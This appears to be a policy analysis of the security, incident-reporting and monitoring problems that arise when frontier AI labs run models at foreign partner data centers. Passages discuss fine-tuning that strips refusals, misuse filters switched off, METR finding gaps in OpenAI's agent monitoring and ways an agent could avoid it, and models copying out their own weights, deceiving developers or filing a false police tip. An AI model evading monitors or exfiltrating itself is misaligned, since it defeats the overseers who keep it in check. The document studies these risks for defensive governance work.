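| Terms | Whom they bind | Protection for weights | Main concern | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | Some, for Microsoft's technology | China, surveillance | Text unpublished |
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | Exporters and approved data centers | License for large closed models; site security duties | Spread of chips and models to rivals | Never enforced, now mostly repealed |
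| US–UAE partnership, 2025 | The two governments | None stated | Diversion of US technology | Outline published |
| G42 and Humain licenses, 2025 | Chip exporters and recipients | Unknown | Diversion of chips | Conditions unpublished |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic | License before any transfer | Foreign access to hacking abilities | Withdrawn |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centers | None | Chinese companies renting chips | In force |

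On the public evidence, these contract and licence terms mainly keep American chips away from China. The two terms that dealt directly with exporting models no longer apply. Conditions that bar Chinese staff or require an American operator make theft by China harder, and the same guards and door records may catch other thieves. But at a site with a state-linked landlord, the main suspect is often the host state, which is the customer under these terms.

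A host government's need for chips arguably protects the weights anyway. A government that wants hundreds of thousands of chips a year has a strong reason not to be caught stealing from an American lab, and Washington can punish it more severely than any arbitrator could. This argument is stronger for a host still waiting for most of its chips than for one that already has them. It also assumes that someone would detect the theft and that the US administration would be willing to punish a partner for it.

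An assessor should ask the chip owner and the operator for the license conditions, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The lab may never have seen them, because the license belongs to the companies that ship and receive the chips. Any condition that helps protect weights can go into the lab's own contract, so that breaking the license also gives the lab a right to suspend. The assessor should also check for conflicts, such as a nationality rule in the license that could keep some of the lab's engineers or inspectors out of the building.

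If the licence conditions cover only chips, the lab can ask the Commerce Department to add terms on model weights before it approves the next shipment. The partner will probably be most willing to agree then, because it will still want those chips.

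## Reporting incidents that begin at a partner's site

A breach of a contract or chip license can be punished only if someone discovers it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice all require frontier labs to report serious incidents to a government. The duty falls on the lab, but at a partner's site the first person to notice a break-in will usually work for another company. The two American laws also don't cover most thefts of model weights.

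| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, but signing the code is voluntary |
| When stolen weights count | Only if the theft results in death or injury | Only if the theft results in death or injury | Under the code, whenever an unauthorized actor gets access |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
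| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office, plus national authorities where applicable |
| Event abroad | Probably covered | Covered if the model also operates in New York | Probably covered if the lab offers the model in the EU |

Both American laws also require a lab to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

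### Theft without injury in California and New York

SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
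- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If someone copied the complete weights at the example site and nobody was hurt, the lab would not have to report it to California. The copy could still lead to injuries years later in another country. SB 53 would then require a report, but only if the lab discovered the connection to the copied weights, which it might never do.

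The value of the model doesn't change this. SB 53 counts intangible property, and a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, but the law's $1 billion threshold applies only when the model itself does something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Theft by a person doesn't meet that test, although a model copying its own weights out of the building might.

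The law's whistleblower section has a wider definition, which covers a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which of the lab's employees are protected, but it does not widen the duty to report. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, amendments removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The section therefore does not protect the 655 people at the example site who do not work for the lab, and the maximum penalty for one violation is less than three hours of the site's sales.

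The RAISE Act will be stricter on timing but no broader. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the version the governor signed in March 2026, covers the same four kinds of incident, with the same injury condition. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's regulator, unlike California's, will have broad rulemaking power. The regulator could use that power to explain how the deadline applies when an incident begins at a partner's site. The firm also warns that both states' laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration's campaign against state AI regulation.

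Neither New York's law nor California's excludes events abroad. New York's applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which would include a model that the lab serves from Abu Dhabi and also sells in New York. California's SB 53 has no stated territorial limit. American courts often presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders, but for a lab based in California, a failure to report would take place in California.

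### What the EU code requires for stolen weights

The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident, in the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is a failure or other incident involving an AI system that leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to health
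- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers stolen weights, which the list does not mention. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "exfiltration" of weights. Exfiltration includes unauthorized access to the weights as well as their transfer, so an incident can count even if the weights never leave the data center. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. For other incidents, the deadline is 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm.

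A lab reluctant to report a theft that has harmed nobody could argue that it is not a "serious incident" and that the five-day deadline therefore never applies. The lab could rely on the AI Act's definition, which prevails where the code uses a term that the act defines. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also finds that the code does not settle the criteria for reporting and gives labs some leeway. I think the lab would have the weaker case, because the drafters had no reason to list exfiltration if it did not count. But Meta could make the argument more easily, because it did not sign the code and has only the act's vaguer duty.

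The phrase "unauthorized actor" could also be ambiguous abroad. Officials who copy the weights under a host-state order have authority under local law, but the lab should treat their access as reportable because it did not authorize them.

If investigators find that a server was opened but see no sign that anyone reached the weights, the event may be a near miss, which the code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident. After a near miss, a signatory may have to revise its Model Report, the risk document it files with the AI Office. Neither American law requires labs to report near misses of this kind.

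In the EU, serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models have their own reporting template, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's draft guidelines on incident reporting are a separate document about Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. The European Commission (2025) states in the guidelines that they do not deal with the duty on general-purpose models.

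The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough. If a lab reports an incident late because its partner didn't disclose it, the lab can probably expect questions before any fine.

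### Whose knowledge counts as discovery

The partner and the operator have no duty of their own to report a theft of the lab's model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only host or use other developers' models are not "frontier developers" under New York's RAISE Act. California's SB 53 also excludes them, because it defines the term by who trained the model. Even if the partner trains frontier models itself, it has to report only incidents involving its own models. Both states let members of the public report incidents, so a technician could report the theft, but the California office that receives these reports has to review only those from developers.

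None of the three texts settles whether a lab has discovered an incident when only its partner's staff know about it. On a narrow reading, the reporting period starts when someone at the lab finds out. On a wide reading, what the partner's staff know counts as the lab's knowledge, because the partner is doing the lab's work.

Older data breach laws differ on when a customer is treated as knowing about a breach at its supplier. European privacy regulators normally consider the customer aware once the supplier has told it. US health privacy rules are stricter, and treat a hospital as knowing whatever its staff and agents know or would have known with reasonable diligence. Whether a supplier counts as an agent depends largely on how much control the hospital has over its work. If a court applied that test to a data center, a lab that closely directed the operator's technicians would be more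 likely to be treated as knowing what they knew. That would be awkward, since close direction is also good security practice.

The wording favors the narrow reading in California, where the duty refers to the developer "discovering" the incident, and in the EU, where it refers to signatories who "become aware". New York's wording is less clear. The 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief, or with "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", but the act does not specify who must make that determination. Davis Wright Tremaine takes it to be the developer, which is the natural reading, though a prosecutor could argue that the operator's own finding is enough.

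A December 2025 memorandum from New York's governor, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would have let a lab describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company had modified its model. The final act's reporting section omits this provision, which would not have covered an unmodified model at another company's data center. The act does let a large developer argue that another company was responsible for the harm, but this defense does not excuse a late report.

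A narrow reading is fairer to the lab, which cannot report an incident it has not been told about. But it also gives the lab a reason not to ask its partner about incidents, because the reporting deadline starts only when the lab learns of one.

### A break-in at the example site

This hypothetical timeline is set in March 2027, when all three sets of rules are due to be in force. It assumes the lab signed the EU code and offers the same model in New York and Europe.

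| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | A technician finds a server open, with a device wired to its memory. Nobody had scheduled a repair. A guard has a broken wrist after a struggle with an intruder. The technician tells the operator's local manager. |
| Tuesday 2 March | The operator starts an investigation and does not tell the lab. |
| Friday 5 March | The investigators conclude that someone probably copied the weights. |
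| Saturday 6 March | A host-state order forbids the partner and the operator's local company to disclose the incident. |
| Friday 12 March | The operator's head office in the home state decides that the order does not bind it and tells the lab. |

The timeline includes the guard's wrist injury because neither American law would require a report without an injury. A lab could still dispute that the access to the weights "resulted in" the injury. The definition has the strange effect that a struggle at the door could make the theft reportable when the loss of the whole model would not.

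The due dates below use calendar days and ignore any extra time for weekends.

| Rule | Due if the technician's knowledge counts | Due if only the lab's knowledge counts | Lab's position on 12 March under the wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 4 March | 15 March | Eight days late |
| EU code, five days | 6 March | 17 March | Six days late |
| SB 53, 15 days | 16 March | 27 March | Four days left |

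If the break-in also posed an imminent danger to life, the 24-hour warning would be due on 2 March or 13 March. Because the wide reading might prevail, the lab should send all its reports on 12 March, even if incomplete. The EU code allows incomplete reports, since signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and note what is missing.

The host-state order does not cancel the lab's duties at home. The EU code permits redactions needed to comply with other EU law, but not with the law of a host state. It does allow exceptions to its deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", which a lab might try to invoke. The host state could prosecute any of the lab's local staff who helped prepare the report, so only staff outside the country should handle it.

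After the initial EU report, the lab must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The code treats an incident as resolved once the lab has put the harm right "if possible" and dealt with the remaining risk, so a theft of weights can count as resolved even if the thief still has a copy.

### Clauses that would have shortened the delay

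The lab's best chance to learn of the break-in was in the five days before the secrecy order arrived. Several contract terms could have helped it do so.

| Term | When the lab would have known | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| Every company reports a suspected breach straight to the lab, the same day | 1 March | 11 |
| Door, camera and server alerts go automatically to the lab in its home state | 1 March, if someone is watching | 11 |
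| The operator reports a breach once it has confirmed it | 5 March | 7 |
| The partner confirms every Monday that it has received no secret order | 8 March, when the confirmation fails to arrive | 4 |
| The partner gives the same confirmation on the first of each month | 1 April | 0 |

The duty to report suspected breaches should bind the staffing agency as well as the operator, because the technician works for the agency. The technician also needs a phone number at the lab and a promise from the agency not to punish anyone for calling it. The EU code asks signatories to tell third parties about direct channels for reporting incidents, so a lab that has signed it can present the phone number as compliance rather than distrust.

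Automatic alerts are the most valuable of these terms because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to call. They also help preserve evidence. The Commission wants labs to track information continuously because traces of an incident are often scattered and soon overwritten, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If the partner's cameras recorded over their footage every seven days, the images of the intruder would have been gone by 8 March, four days before the lab heard anything.

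### Promises that go beyond the law

A lab can promise to report more than the law requires, and in California that promise can become enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Breaking the framework, or making a materially false statement about following it, can bring the same penalty as failing to report an incident. A developer that materially changes the framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

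An assessor should therefore check whether Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53, commits the lab to report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, and to collect incident reports from partners' sites. If either commitment is missing, the lab could add it in one sentence, and California's attorney general could then enforce it.

In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. This could alert other labs to a new way of attacking servers. However, members did not promise to disclose thefts, and the agreement does not cover data center operators outside the group.

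### When the lab itself is slow to notice

Reporting can also be slow when no partner is involved. Suppose a lab tests a model on its own machines, the model submits a false tip to a police website, and the lab takes two months to notice and warn the police.

If nobody was hurt and the model was not deceiving the lab to escape its controls, the tip would probably not describe a critical safety incident under SB 53, and no statutory reporting deadline would apply. At its own data center, the lab would at least have all the evidence and could investigate without a landlord's permission. At the example site, another company would have much of the evidence and might have reasons not to share it.

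The comparison is limited, since a server with its cover off is easier to spot than one form submission among a huge number of automated actions, and a break-in should therefore be detected sooner. But a reporting deadline of 72 hours or five days doesn't limit the total delay if it starts only when the lab detects the incident. An assessor should ask when each of the lab's last few incidents happened, how long the lab took to detect it, and how long it then took to report it.

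### Confidential reports or publication

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislature justified its exemption by finding that a published report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to the incident. That is a real concern at a foreign site. Other attackers would learn from a detailed report which server model to target and which kind of device to use, possibly before anyone had fixed the weakness at other sites. Publicly accusing a host state could also end its cooperation with the investigation.

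Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. In the United States, pilots and mechanics can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalize those who promptly report an unintentional violation. The European Commission has tried to reassure AI labs in a similar way by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The case for publication is that other people need the information to protect themselves. If the partner at the example site hosts another lab in a second building, that lab should know about the break-in, but California's law only provides for sharing reports within government. The public gets yearly summaries without names, and the March 2027 incident could not appear in one before January 2028. Because there are so few frontier labs, a summary vague enough to hide the lab's identity would probably be too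 vague to help anyone choose a data center.

Secrecy also protects the companies from embarrassment. A state-linked partner would have little to fear from a report that California kept confidential, and the lab, which may need the partner's chips and money, would have little reason to press the matter. A US securities rule adopted in 2023 may force some disclosure. It requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it covers systems they use as well as those they own, but the lab itself decides whether an incident is material.

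Aviation uses confidential reports for near misses and public investigations for crashes. Labs could do the same. A report of an opened server with no sign of theft could stay confidential. If someone probably took the model weights, the lab should tell regulators and the partner's other tenants at once, then publish an account within 90 days, a common limit for disclosing software flaws. The contract should set that deadline in advance, because after a theft the partner and the host state could easily find reasons to delay publication.

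## Testing and monitoring models that run on a partner's machines

Moving a model abroad affects testing less than the labs' other safety commitments, because a model's capabilities depend mainly on its weights. The result of a capability test, such as whether the model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon, still holds at the example site if the lab sends the same weights there. Fingerprints and inference verification can confirm that the weights match.

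This works only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. Five changes can break the link between the test and the site.

| Change at the site | What to check | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a national customer | Which versions the site runs and who may change them | A fingerprint for every version, each with its own dated test results |
| Altered or missing misuse filters | Whether every conversation passes through the filters the lab tested | Attestation that covers the filters, plus test prompts sent from ordinary accounts |
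| A different system around the model | Which tools, data and permissions the model has | Test results from a copy of the site's real setup |
| Logs that do not reach the lab | Who receives them, how soon and with what removed | The lab's own test conversations, found complete in the logs |
| Training or research at the site | Which jobs run there and which monitors cover them | A list of all jobs, matched against a list of monitored ones |

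### Fine-tuning, filters and tools

Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a relatively small set of examples. It adds little dangerous knowledge unless the examples contain some, but it can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of that training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken the model's refusals. Newer models may be less affected than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but an assessor should not assume that a version tuned on a ministry's documents refuses the same requests as the version the lab tested.

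Misuse filters are usually separate programs that read prompts and replies and block dangerous ones. Someone can switch them off without changing the model's weights, so a matching fingerprint for the weights doesn't show that the filters are running. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off.

A lab can check for missing filters by sending prompts the filters should block. If the filters were missing on 1% of the example site's machines and each prompt went to a random machine, about 300 test prompts would give the lab a 95% chance of reaching at least one unfiltered machine (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An operator who recognized the test accounts could route their prompts only to machines with filters, so the accounts need to look like those of ordinary customers. If a ministry uses a separate access point to the model, the lab needs a test account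 there too.

The system around a model affects what the model can accomplish. OpenAI calls this system the "harness" and notes that it can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A model that the lab tested as a chatbot could do much more after a ministry connects it to databases and lets it run programs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, partly allows for this by treating a one-time capability test as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

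### The UAE version of ChatGPT

The clearest public example of a national version is the ChatGPT project that OpenAI and G42 were working on in February 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that the companies were adapting ChatGPT to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor, which published the story, that the UAE government would be the user. The claim about politics has weaker support, since it comes from one unnamed person who had worked on the project and said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a line consistent with the monarchy's.

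It is easy to confuse this project with two other plans:

- When it announced Stargate UAE, OpenAI said the country would be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide. This is about access and does not imply a different model.
- OpenAI also planned to keep offering its global ChatGPT in the UAE, with restrictions where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Albergotti reported that it would tell users when a restriction applied.

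The government version therefore existed as a project, but neither company appears to have announced its launch by early December 2026. The Abu Dhabi deals signed in November do not settle whether it has launched. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports a series of agreements that followed a meeting between the emirate's crown prince and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A senior official said the partnership began early in the year, and the emirate's Department of Government Enablement plans to make AI agents part of its workforce (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) reports that the state oil company has its own agreement with OpenAI and G42.

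The dates fit the February report, but the government could be using OpenAI's standard models for all of this. If officials were already using a special version, it was probably running somewhere other than Stargate UAE, whose first buildings were not yet in service.

The public record is just as thin on who can change the model. Albergotti explains that OpenAI adapts its models for local markets with further training on top of the existing model, because retraining from scratch would cost too much. That suggests OpenAI makes the changes and G42 advises. It does not rule out that G42 could tune the model further, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust its filters. Neither company has said publicly who can read the government's conversations. An assessor should put these questions to OpenAI:

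- Does G42 hold a copy of the weights, or does it only send requests to a service that OpenAI runs?
- Can OpenAI refuse a change, and does it test each new version before officials use it?
- Who stores the conversations, and can OpenAI's staff read the ones its monitors flag?
- Do OpenAI's rules against misuse apply in full to government accounts?

The last two questions matter especially for a politically tuned model. OpenAI's governance framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes campaigns to manipulate public opinion, among its four main risks. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A chatbot that avoids criticizing a royal family is not an influence campaign, and technology companies have long censored content to operate in some countries. But if a government used its version for such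 a campaign, OpenAI would depend on monitoring to notice, and the government might control the logs.

### Getting logs out of the example site

Government customers have good reasons to keep their conversations private, since officials may paste in cabinet papers or police files. Anthropic has already set a precedent in the United States, where it did not monitor the use of Claude Gov on Amazon's classified clouds.

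Even with a willing customer, the volume of logs is a problem. The example site produces 10 million tokens per second, or about 3.5 terabytes of text a day. If the lab capped all traffic except replies at 1 megabit per second to slow theft of the model's weights, only 10.8 gigabytes of logs could leave each day, about 0.3% of the text the model writes. The lab would lose nearly all its view of how people use the model.

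The lab could get around this by running its monitoring program on the logs on site, inside an enclave, and sending back only the conversations the program flags, plus a random sample. If an average reply is 500 tokens, the site produces about 1.7 billion replies a day. A monitor that flagged one in 100,000 would pick out about 17,000 conversations. At 20 kilobytes each, they would take up about 350 megabytes, leaving room for roughly 500,000 randomly sampled conversations if nothing else used the connection.

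The random sample is a safeguard in case a broken or altered monitor flags nothing. The program should also number each conversation and sign the record, so that the lab can see whether any are missing.

The lab could also send every reply through its own servers in the home state and copy the text there. This adds no traffic at the site, but it slows replies and would not work if the customer or local law required conversations to stay in the country.

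A ministry might compromise by letting a few named lab employees read only flagged conversations. If it refuses even that, the lab should assume that nobody will catch what the filters miss. The lab could then offer a less capable model, whose misuse would do less damage.

### Promises to retest a modified model

The frameworks all allow for retesting, but mostly when a model becomes more capable. A small amount of tuning for a national customer could weaken a model's safeguards without making it more capable.

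The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as enabling fine-tuning, if they mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. So OpenAI decides for itself whether a UAE version needs new tests.

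In its governance framework, OpenAI says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning might stop holding. An assessor can ask for this document specifically. For any model bound for Abu Dhabi, it should mention tuning by a partner and the loss of usage logs, since both are foreseeable.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold gain in effective computing power, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Tuning a model for a local dialect would probably not have met either condition. Anthropic's current policy relies more on its regular Risk Reports, which cover all publicly deployed models. A model that only one ministry can use might not count as publicly deployed, although Anthropic listed Claude Gov in its February 2026 report.

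California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. Making a model available to any outside party counts as deployment, so supplying a version only to a ministry does not exempt it. But the law does not define "substantially modified," and a lab could say that its changes were too small to count.

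The EU's Code of Practice has the most demanding rules on when a lab must reassess a model. A lab that has signed the code must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools and a change in how people use the model. If the lab makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the EU market.

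OpenAI could argue that the code does not require a new assessment for a version sold only to the UAE government, because that version would never reach the EU market. But the European Commission's guidelines treat a lab's later changes to a model as part of the same model's life cycle, which weakens that argument, so the question seems open. If G42 did the tuning, it would be unlikely to take on a lab's duties. As a rough test, the guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

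### Models that never leave the lab

A lab can also use a model for its own research without selling it, perhaps at a foreign site with spare chips. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Its Preparedness Framework also covers significant internal agents that are much more capable than earlier systems. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Signatories to the EU code also run lighter tests at set points during development, though the AI Act's duties mostly concern models that are on the market or intended for it.

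These rules apply wherever the machines are, so a lab can't avoid them by moving research abroad. But they don't appear to require the lab to tell readers that the research took place on a partner's machines, so an assessor will have to ask.

### Outside reviewers and foreign sites

Several labs let outside evaluators see much more in 2026 than before. The exercise most relevant to a foreign site tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system, starting on 21 July. The two evaluators could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

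METR estimated that OpenAI's internal monitoring system could check only 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, and found several ways an agent could have avoided it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR has not checked the fixes.

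OpenAI has since extended its coverage to every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the layers of the system:

1. Probes read the model's internal activity as it runs.
2. An AI reviewer examines its behavior.
3. An investigating agent looks into suspicious cases, with a further automated investigation behind it.
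4. People respond.

The probes have to run next to the model, so at a partner-operated site, that part of OpenAI's monitoring would be on machines that another company controls. An administrator there might be able to switch it off. OpenAI would need to treat it as a warning whenever a probe stops reporting.

At Anthropic, six METR employees now work with access close to that of the company's own staff. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

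Giving evaluators the same access as a lab's employees is a good aim for the lab's own offices. At a partner's site, though, the lab may not know who opened a server or changed a setting, so METR would also need the door records and administrator logs. The partner's contract therefore has to admit the lab's evaluators as well as its inspectors.

METR's freedom to describe the limits on its access could still help. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR asked to examine a foreign site and could not, it could report that too.

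OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with nearly the same access inside a lab as an employee, though these agreements give less.

| Assessor | Published scope | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against OpenAI's intentions in training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
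| Goodfire | What happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI monitor and correct training | Not stated |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then another test of its monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December |

None of these scopes appears to include a data center abroad. METR's work might cover one indirectly if OpenAI had carried out its largest run there, because METR will see saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run. METR would still be studying the model's behavior rather than physical access to the building.

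The terms limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce may not publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped", and Apollo needs OpenAI's written confirmation or its own independent proof before it can publish something an employee said. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers complained that the program falls far short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but thinks well of the four assessors and is glad the work is happening.

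Transluce has the right to ask OpenAI for more access and to publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. This may be the most useful term for a customer worried about Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. If Transluce asked then to compare the tested models with those running in Abu Dhabi, customers would learn something even from a refusal, because Transluce could publish it.

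*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organization GovAI, recommends a minimum scope that covers the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Partner-operated sites would be a sensible addition for any lab that has them.

### The example site with an unchanged model and with a new one

The table lists the minimum checks when the lab serves a finished model at the example site and when it trains a new model there.

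| Check | Serving an unchanged model | Training a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One approved fingerprint, checked at every start | Attested training code, and a record of every saved version |
| Capability tests | Complete before the weights leave home | Repeated during the run |
| Misuse filters | Covered by attestation and tested daily | Often absent, so strict limits on who and what can use the model |
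| Monitoring | Flagged conversations and a random sample | Every agent, training job and evaluation, with an alarm if a monitor goes silent |
| Data | Users' prompts | Signed training data, checked for changes on arrival and during the run |
| Documents | Test results and a list of versions on site | A written safety case that names the site, before the run starts and at each stage |
| Outside review | Occasional comparison of the site with the tested setup | Continuous access to the run's records, plus visits |

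A lab can monitor a model being served by checking its weights against the approved fingerprint. Any difference is a reason to stop. This check doesn't work during training, because the weights are supposed to change and there is no correct fingerprint to compare them with.

If a lab saves a version of its model every hour during a 90-day training run, it will have 2,160 versions. Testing one a week would cover about 13 and leave more than 2,100 untested on the partner's hardware. Many of these may lack the finished model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which would make them more useful to a thief. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents because the incidents arose much earlier in development.

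OpenAI's own guidance supports treating the two cases differently. *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for keeping models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, while its measures for released models concentrate on misuse and misalignment at scale. *How we measure alignment* (2026) relies on monitoring during training as well as fixed tests. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it says OpenAI is still working toward full safety cases. At the example site, the sandbox, the monitors and the evidence for the documents would all depend partly on the partner's machines.

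Based on the METR figures, if agents at the example site produced 10 million tokens per second and the monitors covered only 75% to 94% of them, between 600,000 and 2.5 million tokens per second would go unmonitored. OpenAI had that level of coverage on its own systems, which were not in a data center owned by a state-linked partner.

One advantage of training is that no customers are waiting for replies, so the lab could apply the 1 megabit per second cap to all outgoing traffic. Copying the weights over the network would then take months. But the cap would also keep most of the monitoring records from leaving the data center, so the lab would have to analyze them on site.

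Tampering is the strongest reason for caution. Altering a model at a serving site puts that site's users at risk, but the lab can replace the model with a clean copy. If someone alters the training data or code, the lab may build a hidden flaw into the model, which it could miss in testing and send to every site. A lab that can meet all the serving checks at the example site would have good grounds to run a finished model there, but it should keep frontier training at home until it can detect changes to training data or code without relying on the partner.

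## Preparing for attack, seizure or withdrawal

The checks on a model at a foreign site work only if the building is standing and the lab can reach the machines there. Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers in 2026 showed that a lab can't count on either condition.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE. Another drone landed near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

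Early accounts were too optimistic. Fortune (2026) described the disruption as localized and limited. AWS at first expected repairs in Bahrain to take "at least a day", according to Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which reproduces the company's status posts.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that are meant to fail independently. The drones badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain later in March, and the whole Bahrain region went offline in April when another zone failed. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site too, according to Tom's Hardware's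 *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

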